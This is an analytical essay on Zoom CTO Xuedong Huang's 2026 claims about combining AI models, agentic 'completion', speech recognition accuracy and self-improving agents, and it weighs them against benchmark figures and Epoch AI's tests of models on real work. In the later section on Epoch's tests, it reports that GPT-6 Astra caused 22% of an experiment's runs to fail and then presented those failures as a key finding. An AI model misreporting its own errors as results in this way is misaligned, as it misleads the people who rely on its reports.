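Huang's results support the claim that combining models can raise scores, since the combination beat both of its parts in all three comparisons. It is less clear how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from using more computing on each question. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which works longer on an answer than GPT-5, scored 42.0% on the exam against GPT-5's 35.2%, and 65.2% on DeepSearchQA against 59.4%, so extra computing by one model added about 6 or 7 points. Zoom's gain on DeepSearchQA is much larger, so the method probably added something there. On the exam, the gains are small enough for extra computing to explain most of them. A fairer test would run the same procedure with several copies of one model.

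It is a different claim that combining models can replace progress in the models themselves, and the evidence goes against it. A system that picks between two answers cannot be right when both are wrong. If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 65% of the exam's questions:

1 − (0.648 × 0.542) = 0.649

The real ceiling is lower, because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. Models that revise their answers can sometimes exceed it, but raising it substantially takes better models. In December, for example, Zoom's score rose from 48.1% to 53.0%, which Huang credited to GPT-5.2. That gain of 4.9 points was more than twice the combination's earlier lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

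Single models also caught up quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 50.0%, the day after Zoom announced its 48.1%. Zoom's 53.0% was not beaten until February 5, 2026, when Anthropic reported 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

When Zoom updated its leaderboard on July 23, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led the full exam with 64.7%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with 64.5%. Zoom ranked fourteenth. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an openly available model, scored 56.0%. On the text-only questions, for which fewer of the leading companies report scores, Zoom was still second with 55.2%, behind another Kimi model with 55.5%.

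The developers reported all of these scores themselves. Copies of the exam also appear in search results, so an agent with web access may simply look up an answer. Many developers, including Zoom, say they filter out such pages, but Zoom warns that the filters may be imperfect. Zoom could presumably raise its score again by adding newer models, as it did with GPT-5.2, but its July leaderboard still listed the result from December.

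## Huang's account of where AI is heading in 2026

In 2026 Huang wrote less about exam scores and more about whether AI could finish the work people gave it. He made two predictions for the year in Zoom's *AI technology trends for 2026*, published on January 13. He expected relying on a single model to "increasingly become a competitive risk", and he expected people to spend far less time on "work about work", such as scheduling meetings and updating project status, because agents would do it. He gave no figure for either prediction, so nobody can check them as precisely as his earlier forecasts of speech recognition errors.

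### From conversation to completion

In his essay *When action catches up to ideas* (April 9, 2026), Huang called 2026 the "Year of Completion" and described a sales call that ends with a decision on price. Zoom's software would pick out the next steps, update the customer's record, start a draft proposal, alert the finance department for approval and schedule the follow-up, "all without manual coordination". The finance approval seems to be the only point where a person could catch a mistake by the software, such as a wrong price.

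Huang also reported internal tests in which the federated system cut the cost of work such as meeting summaries by up to 20 times, or to 5% of the original cost at best. That is close to the figure of under 6% that he gave in 2023. Customers were now bearing some of the cost. Zoom had launched its assistant at no extra charge to paying customers, but it notes below the April essay that features depend on a balance of AI credits and that some may require further payment.

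Huang also focused on cost in a talk at the annual meeting of the Silicon Valley VIP Club. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reported the talk on August 18. He summed up his view as "C2C", from conversation to completion. He said that frontier models are all very powerful, but they are built for almost every kind of task and consume a lot of resources. A company with one specific task, he said, could post-train a small language model for it, perhaps at a small fraction of the cost of Gemini or ChatGPT. He said a company's "moat", its lasting advantage over competitors, was completing tasks more cheaply and efficiently rather than chasing the biggest model.

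Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), who do not sell Zoom's products, support the point about cost. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they wrote that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2", Anthropic's leading public model. They therefore test frontier models in fields where they think the best models matter most, such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Both views can be right because a firm that summarises calls and a firm that designs chips have different needs.

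It is more doubtful that post-training gives a company a moat. The company has to spend money before it saves any. If preparing and maintaining a small model costs $50,000 and saves two cents per request, the company breaks even only after 2.5 million requests. Zoom presumably has that much traffic, but many start-ups do not. The advantage may not last either. The HumanX conference's listing for Huang's talk in Amsterdam on September 23 describes open models as catching up to proprietary ones "overnight". If so, a competitor can soon start from a better base model. A company's own data about its task would be harder to copy than the tuning.

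On the podcast AI and the Future of Work, Huang said that choosing a model always means trading off cost against accuracy. A companion episode, *Designing AI for Accountability and Harmony* (2026), includes his familiar argument that several frontier models together can outperform any one of them.

### Speech recognition after four decades

An agent that acts on a conversation first has to recognize the speech correctly. In *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us*, published on July 24, 2026, Huang looked back over more than four decades in speech recognition. Early systems struggled even with carefully spoken words under controlled conditions. He had come to believe that the real challenge was the diversity of speakers, who include children, older adults and people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or the effects of a stroke.

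The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has collected about 1,000 hours of speech from people whom conventional systems often misunderstand. Zoom tested its commercial transcription service, Scribe, on this dataset and measured a word error rate of 5.72%. The next-best system, from Microsoft, had a rate of 11.99%, and the other six ranged from 12.20% to 21.68%.

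Huang said Zoom had not tuned Scribe for the test. He did not say whether Scribe's ordinary training data included recordings from the project's public dataset. He had claimed human parity for Switchboard but did not do so here, and the result cannot support such a claim because he gave no error rate for human listeners.

He proposed a stricter standard than an average score: "how faithfully it recognizes every voice". By that standard, 5.72% leaves a good deal open. If 90% of the words came from speakers whom Scribe recognised with a 3% error rate, and 10% from speakers with a 30% error rate, the average would still be about 5.7%:

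(0.90 × 3%) + (0.10 × 30%) = 5.7%

The people in the smaller group would find the service close to useless. Error rates for individual speakers, or at least for each condition, would show whether this is happening.

In his September 4 essay *Building AI That Customers Can Trust, Use, and Scale* (2026), Huang called the result "evidence of progress, not proof that speech recognition is solved" and noted that an internal comparison is not an independent certification. He had written in July that the result did not establish clinical readiness, since a misheard word could contribute to a missed symptom. The healthcare software company athenahealth evaluated Scribe's live version for clinical notes, and Huang reported strong recognition of medical terms but gave no figures.

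### The success formula

In the September essay, Huang wrote that "capability is the easy part". The harder question for him was whether that capability survives contact with real work, such as a clinician's note or a customer's call for help. He offered a formula for Zoom AI Services, the platform through which Zoom sells speech recognition, translation and agents to other companies:

Success = (Accuracy × Ease of use) / Inference cost

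If engineers halve the inference cost and nothing else changes, success doubles. Accuracy and ease of use are multiplied together, so a system that is always wrong or that nobody can use scores zero, however cheap it is. Huang likewise said that neglecting accuracy, ease of use or cost turns a promising demo into a failed product.

The formula cannot measure anything as it stands, because its terms have no common units and ease of use has no standard unit. The choice of unit also changes the answer. In the accessibility result, the share of words without an error is roughly 94% for Scribe and 88% for Microsoft's system. Scribe's advantage raises success by only 7% if accuracy means that share, but more than doubles it if accuracy means the number of words per error.

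Taken literally, the formula would even give high scores to bad products. A recogniser that got half as many words right at a quarter of the cost would score twice as high, though its transcripts would be too inaccurate to use. Huang avoids this by saying that accuracy comes first, but the formula does not include that rule.

It is more useful as a guide to priorities. A team that looks only at accuracy may build something too expensive to offer widely. Huang wrote that small differences in cost or speed decide "whether a feature reaches every customer or only a few high-value ones". He made a similar argument in 2024, with his story about the corporation that bought AI licences only for its executives.

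### Agents that revise instructions and code

Two of Huang's 2026 essays describe AI systems that improve through repeated testing. In *From static models to self-improving agents* (February 13, 2026), he wrote that even the most advanced models often make mistakes in customer service because a company's documents tend to cover what to do but not how to do it. The model has to work out the steps again each time, and it may apply a rule wrongly, reason inconsistently or hallucinate.

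Zoom responded by turning such documents into explicit procedures, which it calls an Action-Protocol Book. A policy of refunding unworn shoes within 30 days might become a series of steps: find the order, check the date, refuse if the 30 days have passed, ask whether the customer has worn the shoes, and only then issue the refund. One program invents test cases, another looks for recurring errors in the agent's reasoning, and a third rewrites the book to prevent them. "Self-improving" here means that the written instructions get better, since Zoom does not retrain the model.

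Huang reported that the agent scored 92.8% on its first pass through the retail section of Tau²-Bench, a test of how well agents follow instructions. This was higher than the published results for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2. The gap grew over successive passes, which he took as a sign of superior consistency. But if a task counts only when the agent succeeds on every attempt, the gap would grow even without superior consistency. For example, if a rival scored 88%, then over four independent attempts Zoom's agent would succeed every time on 74% of tasks (0.928⁴) and the rival on 60% (0.88⁴), increasing the lead from about 5 points to 14.

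The system Huang described in September writes kernels, small programs that carry out basic operations on graphics processors, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Its agents propose a change, write the code, test whether it still gives correct results, measure its speed and record lessons for the next attempt. They also use Zoom engineers' knowledge of Nvidia's chips, which the company has written down for them.

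Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench measures how close such code comes to the hardware's theoretical speed limit. Zoom scored 87.8% on the track for quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time. Huang said this was the track's best result. He did not say how much faster or cheaper this work had made Zoom's products, though he wrote that an optimisation matters only when it brings such improvements.

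"Engineers set the goals and constraints," Huang wrote, while AI explores far more possible solutions and "rigorous evaluation" shows which ones are real improvements. This arrangement suits kernels, because a program can compare the output with a known correct answer and time the result. It is riskier in customer service, because if the automated evaluator misreads a refund policy, the optimiser may write that mistake into the book, and the agent will then follow it consistently.

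Speeding up existing code is also much easier to automate than inventing a better way to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had developed but the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Huang offered Zoom's kernel agents only as evidence that AI can optimise a clear target, and they are good evidence of that.

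### Is capability the easy part?

Epoch AI has also tested leading models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the first round in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

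In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard for employees. This supports Huang's view that impressive benchmark scores do not guarantee useful work.

The models' mistakes count against Huang's account. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Cheaper computing or a simpler interface would not have fixed either problem. The models lacked judgement, which is surely a capability and is still the hard part of this kind of work.

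Epoch was also willing to use a model once it was good enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Huang's slogan fits transcription and meeting summaries better, since models already do these well enough to sell and much of the competition is over price and convenience. Epoch's test was also stricter than the use Huang has in mind, because he wants people to stay in control, and a person can fix a flawed draft, though checking and fixing it takes time.

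Huang came close to describing this problem when he listed what the field has not solved. He named less common languages and dialects, crowded and noisy rooms, and "teaching a system to recognize the moments ...". Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong and passes the 100 it is least sure about to a human colleague. The colleague could catch all 50 mistakes if the agent is least sure about the requests it gets wrong, but will see only about five if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. GPT-6 Astra's experiment was an example of the second case, since the model reported its own error as a discovery.

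On the podcast, recorded at the HumanX 2026 conference, Huang said that taste and judgement still belong to people and that he hires for them. Epoch's results are consistent with his view for now. But Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher who had earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. When Huang said in April that AI "should amplify human potential, not replace it", he was describing how companies ought to use the technology. If models acquire better judgement, employers will have to choose whether to follow that principle.

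Huang's essays of February, April, July and September do not mention AGI. The dangers he discusses are close to Zoom's business: a well-written but false summary, software that misses a patient's words, or an agent that acts on a faulty transcript "with complete confidence".
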